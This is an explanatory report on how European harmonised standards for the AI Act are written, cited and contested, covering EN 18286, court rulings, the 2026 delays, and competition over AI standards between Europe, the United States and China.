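The argument about conflicts of interest is sound, but it is not a reason to refuse disclosure, because an engineer can name their employer and stay on the committee. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how publishing the members' identities would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. This commercial argument is fairly strong for draft texts, since some readers could use a free draft instead of buying the standard. It is much weaker for a list of names and employers, because nobody buys a standard to get that information.

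The public enquiry is a real safeguard, but people see a finished draft and not how it came about. In the invented example, they would see "should" without knowing that it had once been "shall" or who had wanted the change. Under the 2025 measures, their comments might also come too late to affect the first version.

Anjinho was not fully satisfied either. In April 2026 she wrote, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not ruled on whether the public interest might also require access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

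On November 25, 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She said the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of their texts and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions for doing so.

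Two days later the European Ombudsman announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She addressed her suggestions, which are not binding, to the Commission because she supervises EU institutions, not private organisations such as CEN and CENELEC.

Opening the platform to the public would not alone show whether companies dominate the committee, because the membership list gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert. Even officials with access to the list can't look up the experts' employers. CEN and CENELEC would first have to collect that information, and could ask consultants about their clients at the same time.

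## How does a voluntary standard gain legal force?

In the European Union, a voluntary standard gains legal force when the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. Providers may still ignore the standard, but if they follow it, the authorities must presume that their systems meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission says this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must show that a system does not comply.

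The Commission has so far cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. It covers quality management and doesn't set a required level of fairness.

### From law to citation

The EU has regulated products such as toys and machinery in this way for decades. For high-risk AI systems, the route has five steps:

1. The law sets essential requirements, which state a result without prescribing a technical solution. For example, the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure.
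2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards on a list of subjects by a deadline.
3. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards, with Commission officials observing.
4. The Commission checks whether each finished standard matches the Act's requirements.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which articles of the Act.

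Suppose two companies sell hiring programs, the high-risk rules apply, and the EU has cited a standard on bias. The Act requires the same result from both companies. The first follows the standard, so an inspector who thinks its program still breaches the Act has to show why. The second uses its own method and has to show that the method works. Under CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard, it would list each essential requirement that cited standards don't fully cover, justify what it did instead, and supply objective evidence that it met the requirement.

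For some systems, following cited standards also saves the cost of an outside assessment. A provider of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place, must generally bring in an outside assessor unless it has fully applied cited standards or the Commission's own specifications. Until one of these exists, the provider must use an outside assessor. Providers of hiring programs assess their own conformity whether or not they follow cited standards.

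General-purpose models don't yet have this route. European Parliament Research's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), reports that the Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026. Companies can use the code of practice to show how they comply, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### The first standard to finish

EN 18286 took almost three and a half years from request to citation. The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The EU did not publish the AI Act until July 2024, so the committee began work while the law was still changing. After CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

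The draft went out for public enquiry on October 30, 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June 2026, while Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates formal adoption to July 12. On October 14 the Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

The enquiry draft defines quality as compliance with the AI Act, whereas ordinary quality management standards also consider what customers expect. (The Commission had asked for a new text because ISO/IEC 42001 has different goals.) The published version may differ in detail, but under the draft the provider of a hiring program would have to:

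- identify the legal requirements that apply to the program, and choose how to meet each one
- assign responsibility for the quality system, including to top management, and make sure that staff are competent
- turn the legal requirements into specifications that someone can test
- write test plans that state which results are acceptable, and keep the results
- control how it collects, labels, stores and deletes data, and check its suppliers
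- review changes to the program and monitor it for as long as anyone uses it
- report serious incidents to the authorities

The duty to report serious incidents could matter for fairness because the draft's definition of them includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and damage to infrastructure. If the provider found a plausible link between its program and unlawful discrimination against women, it would have at most 15 days to report the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for an incident involving critical infrastructure.

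The test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting a result, but the clause sets no required level of fairness. The provider chooses the limits, as it does under the draft standard on bias. In the earlier example, a program selects 45% of one group and 24% of another, a gap of 21 percentage points. A provider whose plan allowed a gap of 30 points could record that as a pass. An auditor could object if the plan had no limit, but would have little basis in this clause for objecting to a generous one.

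The draft's provision on consultation is weaker still, because it says only that a provider "should consider" consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. A provider that consulted nobody could still conform. Yet an example in the same clause calls consulting workers and their representatives essential when developing a recruitment system.

The Act's wording also leaves a small doubt about whether citing EN 18286 creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17. According to the European Commission's 2025 request, the presumption applies to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, which concern the AI system, while the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17 and concerns the provider. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* nevertheless presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17. Because the Commission cited the standard,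 a provider can reasonably expect the authorities to accept it, but if they did not, a court might have to decide whether the presumption applies.

### What is still missing

A provider that follows EN 18286 has a documented way to meet the other requirements, but none of those requirements has a cited standard. European Parliament Research reported in October that all the other requested standards were still being developed.

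| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Cited on October 14, 2026 |
| Bias | Public enquiry opened in October 2026 |
| Logging | Public enquiry opened in May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| Human oversight | German public enquiry announced in August 2026 |
| Transparency | Draft, at an earlier stage than logging and human oversight |
| Risk management, datasets, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment | Under development |

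The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard comes out on schedule and the Commission takes equally long, it could cite that standard in August 2027. The high-risk rules for hiring and credit programs start that December, so providers would have about four months to adapt their products.

### How late standards moved the law

Those rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, list late standards among the causes, along with countries' slowness in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

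| Rules | Original start | Start now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
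| The same marking for new systems, and telling people that they are dealing with a machine | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| The original banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

The first two rows cover the rules on which systems count as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and most of the duties of the companies that make and use them. These requirements and duties include risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and the quality management system. EN 18286 therefore helps providers with a duty that does not start for another year.

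The amendment delayed only some of the transparency duties. The duty to give an employer adequate information about a hiring program now starts in December 2027. The duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot has applied since August 2, 2026. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act that day. The amendment also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and these bans took effect on December 2.

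A rejected applicant's position is less clear. The right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since August 2026, as planned, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that classify a hiring program as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right may have little effect before then.

The postponement will affect some products for much longer than 16 months. If a provider puts a hiring program on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. According to the European Union's recitals, selling a single unit before that date extends this treatment to later units of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell the same program for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

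One part of the amendment makes it easier to test for bias now. Providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or religion, when this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to companies that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Companies now have less excuse to say that data protection law makes such tests impossible, though the tests are not required outside the high-risk rules.

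The high-risk rules could have started on time, with each provider justifying its own methods. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 notes that the essential requirements are written so that someone can assess conformity without harmonised standards. The Parliament and the EU's governments decided that this would cost too much and delayed the law. They thus treated formally voluntary standards as something most companies could not do without.

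The final law sets fixed dates for the rules to start, although the Commission had proposed waiting for the standards. If the standards are late again, the rules will start anyway unless the EU amends the Act a second time.

### Two court rulings

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has twice had to decide the legal status of harmonised standards. In the first case, James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked because the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can make it swell. The companies' dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body.

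In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, because such a standard is part of EU law. Its reasons were that the standard put a directive's requirements into practice, that the Commission had started and supervised the work, and that the standard had legal effects only once its reference was published. These reasons also seem to apply to EN 18286.

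The court also limited the presumption of conformity. It ruled that the presumption existed to let products circulate freely in Europe and did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was good enough under the law on sales contracts. By the same reasoning, conforming to a cited bias standard should not by itself defeat a discrimination claim, so an employer using a program that conforms could still lose to a rejected applicant.

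In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the bodies that sell standards. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. People need to be able to read standards that are part of EU law to know their rights and check whether a product complies, and the court found that this public interest outweighed the commercial harm.

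Since the court's ruling, anyone who asks the Commission for EN 18286 has a strong case for seeing it. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards, or order the Commission to put every standard online. A rejected applicant who obtained the standard could read that the provider must set limits for its tests, but would not learn which limits the provider chose, because those are in the provider's own records.

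### Should private bodies settle questions of rights?

If cited standards are part of EU law, it matters more that private organisations write them. The objection has five premises:

1. Whether a hiring program treats men and women equally enough is a question about a fundamental right, and has no purely technical answer.
2. In a democracy, people who answer to the public should decide such questions. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires any limit on a right to have a basis in law.
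3. The AI Act leaves the question open and relies on standards for the detail.
4. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Voters cannot remove the people who run them, and those whose rights are at stake mostly have no vote on the text.
5. Citation gives the resulting text legal effect.

The conclusion is that private bodies end up settling questions of fundamental rights when they should not.

The first premise is hard to deny, because the main fairness metrics conflict and each protects people from a different kind of error. The second needs some qualification, because legislatures often delegate difficult choices. Committees on machine safety in effect decide how much risk of injury is tolerable, and few people call this undemocratic. But most people agree that fewer injuries are better, whereas they disagree about what fairness requires.

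The third and fifth premises are weaker than they look. The standards written so far mostly let the provider decide how much inequality is acceptable, so the committee has not taken over the legislature's job. This doesn't help a job applicant much, because the decision passes to a company with a commercial interest in it. Citation of a standard also leaves companies free to use another method, though the standard may be the only option a small firm with no lawyers can afford.

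EU law has its own version of the second premise. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that European institutions may not give outside bodies wide discretionary powers. The Commission can respond that it has not done this, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. The strength of that response depends on how much control the Commission really has, and the Commission points to three safeguards.

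The first is the Commission's own review before citation, which the European Ombudsman accepted as substantive. The review guards well against a standard that contradicts the Act or omits one of its requirements. It is less useful on points the Act doesn't address, because a reviewer who finds a tolerance of 30 percentage points has no figure in the law to compare it with. The Commission also badly needs the standards before December 2027, which gives it a reason not to be too strict.

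EU countries and the European Parliament can also object formally if they think a harmonised standard does not fully meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover. The Commission must then decide whether to cite the standard, with or without restrictions, or to withdraw the citation if it has already made one. An applicant or a campaign group can't lodge a formal objection, and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it.

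The Commission can write the rules itself if standards are late, don't comply with its request, or don't sufficiently address fundamental rights. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it adopt "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Representatives of EU governments vote on them, but the Parliament does not. A provider that doesn't follow them has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

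The Commission also can't adopt common specifications if it has already cited a standard that covers the same requirements, or expects to cite one within a reasonable time. That may be why it has not replaced the late standards with common specifications, even though CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines. In July 2026 the recitals to the amendment still listed common specifications as delayed.

Common specifications would move a decision about fairness from a private committee to public officials, but they would not make that decision easier. The Commission would still have to choose a metric and a limit for each use, or leave the choice to providers as the committee has done. It also has fewer technical experts than JTC 21 can call on. The Commission could sensibly decide who must see the results and how large a gap needs special justification, and leave the committee to decide how to test.

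For bias, the Commission would have to act before it cites prEN 18283. During the current enquiry, it could tell JTC 21 that it will not cite a text that lacks, for example, a duty to report several metrics. If the committee refused, the Commission could decline to cite the standard on the ground that it does not sufficiently address fundamental rights, and then write the missing rules itself. After citation, it would first have to withdraw or restrict the reference, by which time companies might already have built their products around the standard.

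## Why do countries not share one standard?

Sharing one standard would save companies and auditors a lot of duplicated work, but some countries would have to accept a text that others prefer. Governments accept this fairly readily for phones, but they are less willing when the text conflicts with their own law or idea of fairness.

### A game with two blocs

Suppose two trading blocs are each drafting a standard for hiring software. The numbers in this example are invented and represent everything a bloc gains from a standard, including easier trade, cheaper audits and protection for its own norms.

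| Outcome | Bloc A gets | Bloc B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both use A's text | 3 | 2 |
| Both use B's text | 2 | 3 |
| Each uses its own text | 1 | 1 |

If blocs A and B both use A's text, leaving would reduce B's payoff from 2 to 1 and A's from 3 to 1. Sharing A's text is therefore stable, and so is sharing B's. Both blocs want to share a text, but each prefers its own.

Two countries can easily fail to agree on a standard if they choose separately. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other's choice, each insists on its own text two-thirds of the time, and they end up with the same text only four times in nine. Each then gets an average payoff of 1.67, less than the 2 it would have had by accepting the other's text at the start. A joint committee helps because it lets them choose a text together. They can also end up with one text if A publishes first and can't back down, because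 B then does best by adopting A's text, which gives A a payoff of 3.

Now suppose each bloc cares so much about its own norm that going alone is worth 2.2. Accepting the other's text still brings only 2, so the side asked to concede refuses. But sharing a text would bring 5 in total, against 4.4 for staying apart, so the side whose text is chosen could give the other anything between 0.2 and 0.8 and leave both at least as well off as they would be alone. In practice, this compensation might be the committee's secretariat, a longer transition period or an annex written for the other side's laws. If going alone is worth more than 2.5 to each bloc, separate texts are better in total, and no compensation can make both blocs prefer sharing.

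In their 2003 article *Setting International Standards*, the political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe point out that differing national standards often inhibit trade, and ask whether technical reasoning or power decides what replaces them. They later answer in *The New Global Rulers* that power does, but that a country's influence depends less on the size of its economy than on whether its standards organisations can supply information in time and present a single position. In an article for The Regulatory Review, they add that this ability depends on how well interested parties are organised at home. Their chapter on ISO and IEC, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, finds that the two organisations' procedures give an advantage to those who get involved early.

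Other scholars give more credit to engineers. JoAnne Yates and Craig Murphy, whose history Büthe discusses in *Engineers as Visionaries?*, see consensus standard-setting as separate from commerce and politics and rooted in engineers' commitment to the public good. This is plausible for bolts, because a test can show which design holds better, but no test can show that equality of opportunity is a better metric than predictive parity. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a later study of ISO, also finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive ISO's work.

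Büthe and Mattli's account explains which side wins when both are determined to agree. It explains less about the second version of the game, in which a well-organised bloc would rather leave than accept the other side's standard.

### Why Europe turned down ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest case of a bloc departing from an international standard concerns ISO/IEC 42001, which covers managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission considered whether the standard would satisfy the AI Act's duty to have a quality management system, and judged it unsuitable. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective.

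Standards for managing organisations usually treat risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that international AI standards tended to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act requires protection for individuals.

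Suppose an employer's hiring program rejects 40 qualified women a year whom it would have accepted if they were men. The employer still fills every vacancy, so it loses little. It estimates a 2% chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost £1 million, an expected loss of £20,000 a year. Correcting the program would cost £100,000. A manager who considers only the employer's objectives could record a low risk and leave the program alone.

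Forty of the women lose the chance of a job every year, and that harm is certain even if nobody sues. Under the Act's definition, this is a serious risk to a fundamental right, even though the employer's expected loss is small.

The contrast is less sharp in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society. A conscientious employer would probably notice the 40 women. But the standard is meant to serve an organisation's own policy and objectives, and the Commission needed one that serves the Act. European negotiators could not have compromised on the definition of risk, because the legislature had already fixed it. Accepting the international text would have left companies without the legal certainty they wanted from a standard, so Europe had a strong reason to write its own, EN 18286.

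Europe accepted some of the international work. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a voluntary European standard, and a company can use both systems together. The JRC thought the international transparency taxonomy, then still in draft, could be a solid foundation for European requirements. It was less satisfied with the existing work on data, which did not tie data quality to the risks a system poses to people. It also ruled out relying on documents that contain only guidance.

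The draft European standard on risk management follows the Act's approach. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to ELOT, and explicitly considers the needs of vulnerable people, according to the ETUC newsletter.

### What pulls towards one text

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, countries must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. They may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. A separate code has similar provisions for bodies that write voluntary standards.

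Countries have lost cases under this rule. An EU regulation once reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while an international food standard let sellers use it for other species if they added a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru challenged the regulation and won in 2002.

Europe would have a better defence for EN 18286, because the Commission has explained why the international standard doesn't suit the Act's purpose. A challenger might reply that the agreement doesn't include fundamental rights among its examples of legitimate aims, although that list is open-ended. It is also unclear how far the agreement, which covers goods, applies to a hiring program sold as an online service. Trade law therefore makes it harder to ignore an international standard, but it is unlikely to force Europe to use one.

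The trade rules also give ISO and IEC much of their authority. Lewis and colleagues describe both as formally grounded in the WTO's principles for reducing trade barriers. A country that wants its norms to count in trade law therefore has a reason to bring them to ISO and IEC.

Cooperation agreements make it easier to share standards. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC, the organisations can work on a text in parallel, and the European bodies can adopt an international standard in full or refer to it. All CEN and CENELEC members must publish an adopted text nationally and withdraw standards that conflict with it. The European Commission says European standards work relies "preferably" on international standards where they fit the Act.

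Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, recommend that European drafters import individual clauses from global standards wherever they can and write their own only for duties with no global counterpart. A company that sells worldwide would then have to reconcile a few passages instead of two whole documents.

Where two separate frameworks remain, a crosswalk can connect them by matching the clauses of one to those of the other in a table. In 2023, NIST and Singapore's digital regulator published a crosswalk between NIST's AI risk framework and AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A company that has documented its tests for one can use the table to find where the same evidence belongs in the other.

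A crosswalk shows that two clauses cover the same subject, but not that a company that meets one also meets the other. A table for ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 would have a row for risk assessment, where the employer in the example could enter its £20,000 estimate. That estimate might be adequate for one standard but useless for the other. Crosswalks save more work when standards differ in layout than when they differ in purpose.

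### The United States

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary, but many organisations outside the United States use it too. It lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, which include being transparent, privacy-enhanced and "fair with harmful bias managed". NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and from ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on terminology, so at that stage American and international texts defined AI systems in nearly the same way.

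In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, a policy document rather than an executive order, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, still listed the revision among the agency's tasks. NIST (2026) released a draft for public comment on December 9, more than 16 months after the plan. The accompanying graphic keeps the first edition's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

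The plan's instruction does not mention fairness or bias, so NIST could follow it and still list fairness as a characteristic. But the first edition explained fairness partly in terms of equity, so a version without that word would have to explain fairness differently. The change would matter abroad, because a crosswalk to the European bias standard depends on what each side means by fairness.

The new draft also has a new name, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0", where SI stands for "super intelligence". NIST (2026) also uses the term in a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in November, which refers to "SI systems" and "agentic SI systems". The taxonomy covers machine learning methods in general, which suggests that NIST has changed the label more than it has narrowed the subject. But other countries' standards and laws refer to "AI systems", so a lawyer comparing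 the texts would have to establish whether an ordinary hiring program counts as SI.

The American vote at ISO belongs to ANSI, a private organisation, and not to the US government. ANSI's members include companies with customers in Europe, and those companies may want a text that Europe will accept, regardless of the White House's view. They can also take their ideas elsewhere, since American industry writes standards in many competing organisations. Büthe and Mattli consider the difference between American and European institutions important because a country whose experts work through rival organisations finds it harder to present a single position.

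In other international meetings, the US administration has put growth first. In June, 34 other nations joined the United States in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing and discussion summary. An executive order that month set up voluntary government access to advanced models before release and gave NIST only a consultative role.

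### China

China is trying to write more of the international standards itself. On November 24, 2026, an official of its market regulator said that China was leading work on 29 basic AI standards at ISO and IEC, and coordinating work on 49 more for particular industries (付, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, *Science and Technology Daily*). The 29 cover subjects including data governance, human–machine interaction, and safety and trustworthiness.

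The country that leads a project usually supplies the editor and often the first draft. By Büthe and Mattli's reasoning, this gives China an advantage when it leads, because other countries then spend their time amending a Chinese text. But China does not control the result, because it has only one vote in SC 42, while European countries together have many. The figures also come from the Chinese government, which is reporting its own success, and they count projects under way, some of which may never become standards.

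China led the development of ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard on data quality. The deputy head of China's electronics standardisation institute said that European bodies had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. However, the EU has not cited any data standard for the AI Act, so following ISO/IEC 5259-4 does not create a presumption of conformity with the Act.

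China can make a national standard compulsory. Since September 2025, companies there have had to follow a mandatory standard on how to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The EU also has a legal duty on labelling, but relies on a voluntary code to explain it. China's regulator has also published 15 national AI standards in foreign-language versions and is having 78 translated into 12 languages. Another country could then adopt a Chinese standard directly, without waiting for ISO's members to agree on one.

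China has also built an organisation of its own. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones. Participants in the Brookings discussion dismissed the organisation as more of an optics exercise, with no Western and few African members, although African countries make up more than a third of the signatories. The criticism that members have not committed to anything specific is stronger, and the announcement does not give the organisation a role in writing standards.

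### Countries with few experts

ISO has 170 national members, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). Only 31 countries, fewer than one in five, were participating in SC 42 at the end of 2020. More have joined since, but joining is easier than voting usefully on drafts, which requires someone to read them.

Suppose a national standards body has two AI experts who can each spare one day a week, or about 90 days a year between them. If reading and commenting on a draft takes three days, they can cover 30 drafts a year. China alone is leading or coordinating 78 projects. The two experts would have to ignore most of those and would have no time left to propose their own.

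The shortage of experts starts well before the committee stage. Tanner and colleagues report that, according to the UN's scientific panel on AI, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. Most countries therefore have few engineers who have built a large AI system and could judge whether a test for one makes sense.

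In the game, these countries get very little from going alone, perhaps 0.5, because they can't afford to write and maintain a standard. They therefore accept whichever text the larger blocs agree on. This is reasonable, since adopting an ISO standard costs a small fraction of writing one. But nobody needs to compensate a country that has no better option, so its view of fairness may have no effect on the text.

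Governments seem to recognize that the problem is a lack of capacity. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, they were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

Help for small ministries is modest so far. ITU, ISO and IEC run an AI Standards Exchange, whose database gives access to over 700 standards and technical reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. Scarabino (2026), in *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026*, lists two other components, a news and networking service and standards-based training due in 2026. Officials can use the database to find out which standards exist, but it doesn't give their ministries more experts.

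### From Seoul to Shanghai

On December 2, 2025 ISO, IEC and ITU issued a joint statement at a two-day summit in Seoul. They made four commitments:

- to consider social as well as technical aspects when developing standards
- to deepen the understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen an inclusive community for developing and applying AI standards
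- to improve cooperation between governments and companies on building capacity

ISO announced that morning that the International AI Standards Summit had more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reports about 270 participants from 49 countries. The later figures are probably closer to the actual attendance.

The second commitment is relevant to the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission complained that international standards protect organisations more than people. If SC 42 acted on it, the next revision of that standard could make harm to individuals the main concern of risk assessment, and Europe would have less reason to keep a separate text. But the statement sets no deadlines, names no standard for revision, and binds three organisations, though their members decide what goes into the standards. Tech.eu's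 *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) calls it "the latest in a string of international overtures".

There were many more meetings in 2026:

| Event | Who took part | Result for AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, June | Seven rich democracies, with guests | Leaders called for a common approach to protecting children online, but did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers |
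| UN Global Dialogue, July | All 193 UN members | Discussion, with a second session planned for May 2027 |
| AI for Good summit, July | ITU and other UN agencies, governments and companies | A new ITU focus group on AI agents |
| World AI Conference in Shanghai, July | China and its guests | The World AI Cooperation Organisation, and a Chinese plan for AI cooperation |

None of these meetings produced a standard, or an agreement by one bloc to use another's. Governments had already found it easier in 2019 to agree on what AI should be like than on working together to achieve it. That year the G20 countries, which include China and Russia, adopted principles taken from the OECD's, but Lewis and colleagues point out that the G20 only "noted" the section on international cooperation.

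The ITU group has the most practical task. *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group will look for ways to keep agents identifiable and under human control. Because the subject is new, no bloc has a finished text to defend, so this resembles the first version of the game more than the second. The opportunity may not last. Speakers at the Brookings discussion thought the United States and China might split on standards for agents.

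Telecommunications companies have a model for avoiding such a split. Standards bodies from Europe, Asia and North America jointly write the specifications for mobile networks through a partnership called 3GPP. Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers* reports that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has signed a letter of intent with its Japanese and South Korean counterparts to explore a similar partnership for AI.

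A single standard might work for the format in which two agents exchange messages. A phone that works in only one country is worth much less to its owner, which is why rivals have kept 3GPP, the mobile standards body, together through several generations of networks. A European rule on fair hiring protects European applicants just as well if no country outside Europe adopts it, so there is little of the pressure to agree on fairness that produced one mobile standard.

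### One standard, or several that recognise each other?

The first argument for a single standard is that companies find it hard to deal with many. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and describes companies that don't know which to follow or whom to hire to check them. Google's charitable arm paid for the report, and Google would gain from simpler rules, but so would a firm with ten employees, which has no department to compare standards.

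Separate standards also become harder to connect as their number grows. Each pair needs a crosswalk, a table that matches one standard's requirements to the other's, so n standards need n(n − 1)/2 crosswalks, or 45 for ten standards. If everyone maps their standard to one shared reference, ten standards need only ten tables. A single standard would also let a buyer in Kenya compare programs from California and Shenzhen on the same test.

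The case against a single standard is partly about quality. A text that every country can accept may require very little, for the same reason that a committee turns "shall" into "should". A mistake in a single global standard would also affect everyone at once, whereas having several standards lets regulators see which works better. Drafting also cannot remove real disagreements. American government lawyers now reject the legal basis for the four-fifths rule, while the European bias standard starts from the list of protected characteristics in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. A shared text on how much inequality is acceptable would have to favour one side or avoid the question.

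Mutual recognition is the usual compromise, but the term covers two different arrangements. In the first, countries accept each other's test results. For example, a laboratory in Ohio checks a hiring program against the European standard, and French authorities accept its report. The provider avoids a second set of tests, and French applicants keep the protection of European rules. In the second, countries accept each other's rules, so the program needs to meet only the American requirements to be allowed into France.

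The second arrangement, mutual recognition, saves companies more money, but the people affected bear the risk. If three countries recognise one another's standards and one of them allows a gap of 30 percentage points between groups, providers have a reason to seek approval there. Faveri and colleagues want consistent rules partly to prevent this. Recognising another country's rules is safe only when they protect people about equally well, and then the two countries could probably have adopted the same text.

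Accepting other countries' test results is more realistic for AI, but it depends on trust in foreign laboratories and on tests being reproducible. Bisconti and Galisai explain that reproducibility is difficult because the same model can give different outputs to the same input. They propose calling a test reproducible if the measured properties stay stable, and having laboratories report how much their results vary.

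The best arrangement is probably for countries to share the parts of a standard that describe and measure, and to set the duties in their own laws. Bisconti and Galisai propose a similar division between industries, in which general standards would supply the methods and the structure of the evidence, and a separate profile for each industry, such as medicine or transport, would set the thresholds. Countries could have profiles too. A provider would count its program's correct and incorrect decisions for each group once, in an agreed format. New York could calculate its impact ratio from those counts, a European inspector could check the metric and tolerance the provider had chosen, and a country with two experts could use the same figures without developing its own test.

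Even measurement involves some choices about values. New York's audits use American categories of race and ethnicity, French law severely restricts collecting such data, and caste, language or region may matter more in other countries. An international standard could specify how to count and how to report uncertainty, but each country would still have to decide which groups to compare.

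## Who adopts the standards, and do they change AI systems?

Companies mostly adopt AI standards because a customer or a law gives them a reason to. It is much less clear whether their systems then treat people better. The best-studied case is New York City's law on bias audits, and more than three years after it took effect, researchers still can't tell whether it has reduced discrimination in hiring.

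### Why companies adopt them

CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes 861 responses from users of standards in all fields, most of them European organisations or small and medium-sized firms. Respondents adopted standards mainly for quality and safety. Much of their everyday use was for legal compliance and requirements for suppliers.

Customers who want evidence about a supplier's AI can ask for a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. KPMG (2025) announced on December 31 that its international organisation had obtained one. Its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States had already done so. Saudi Arabia's standards body, which uses AI in its laboratories to help validate data, obtained a certificate from BSI in March 2026.

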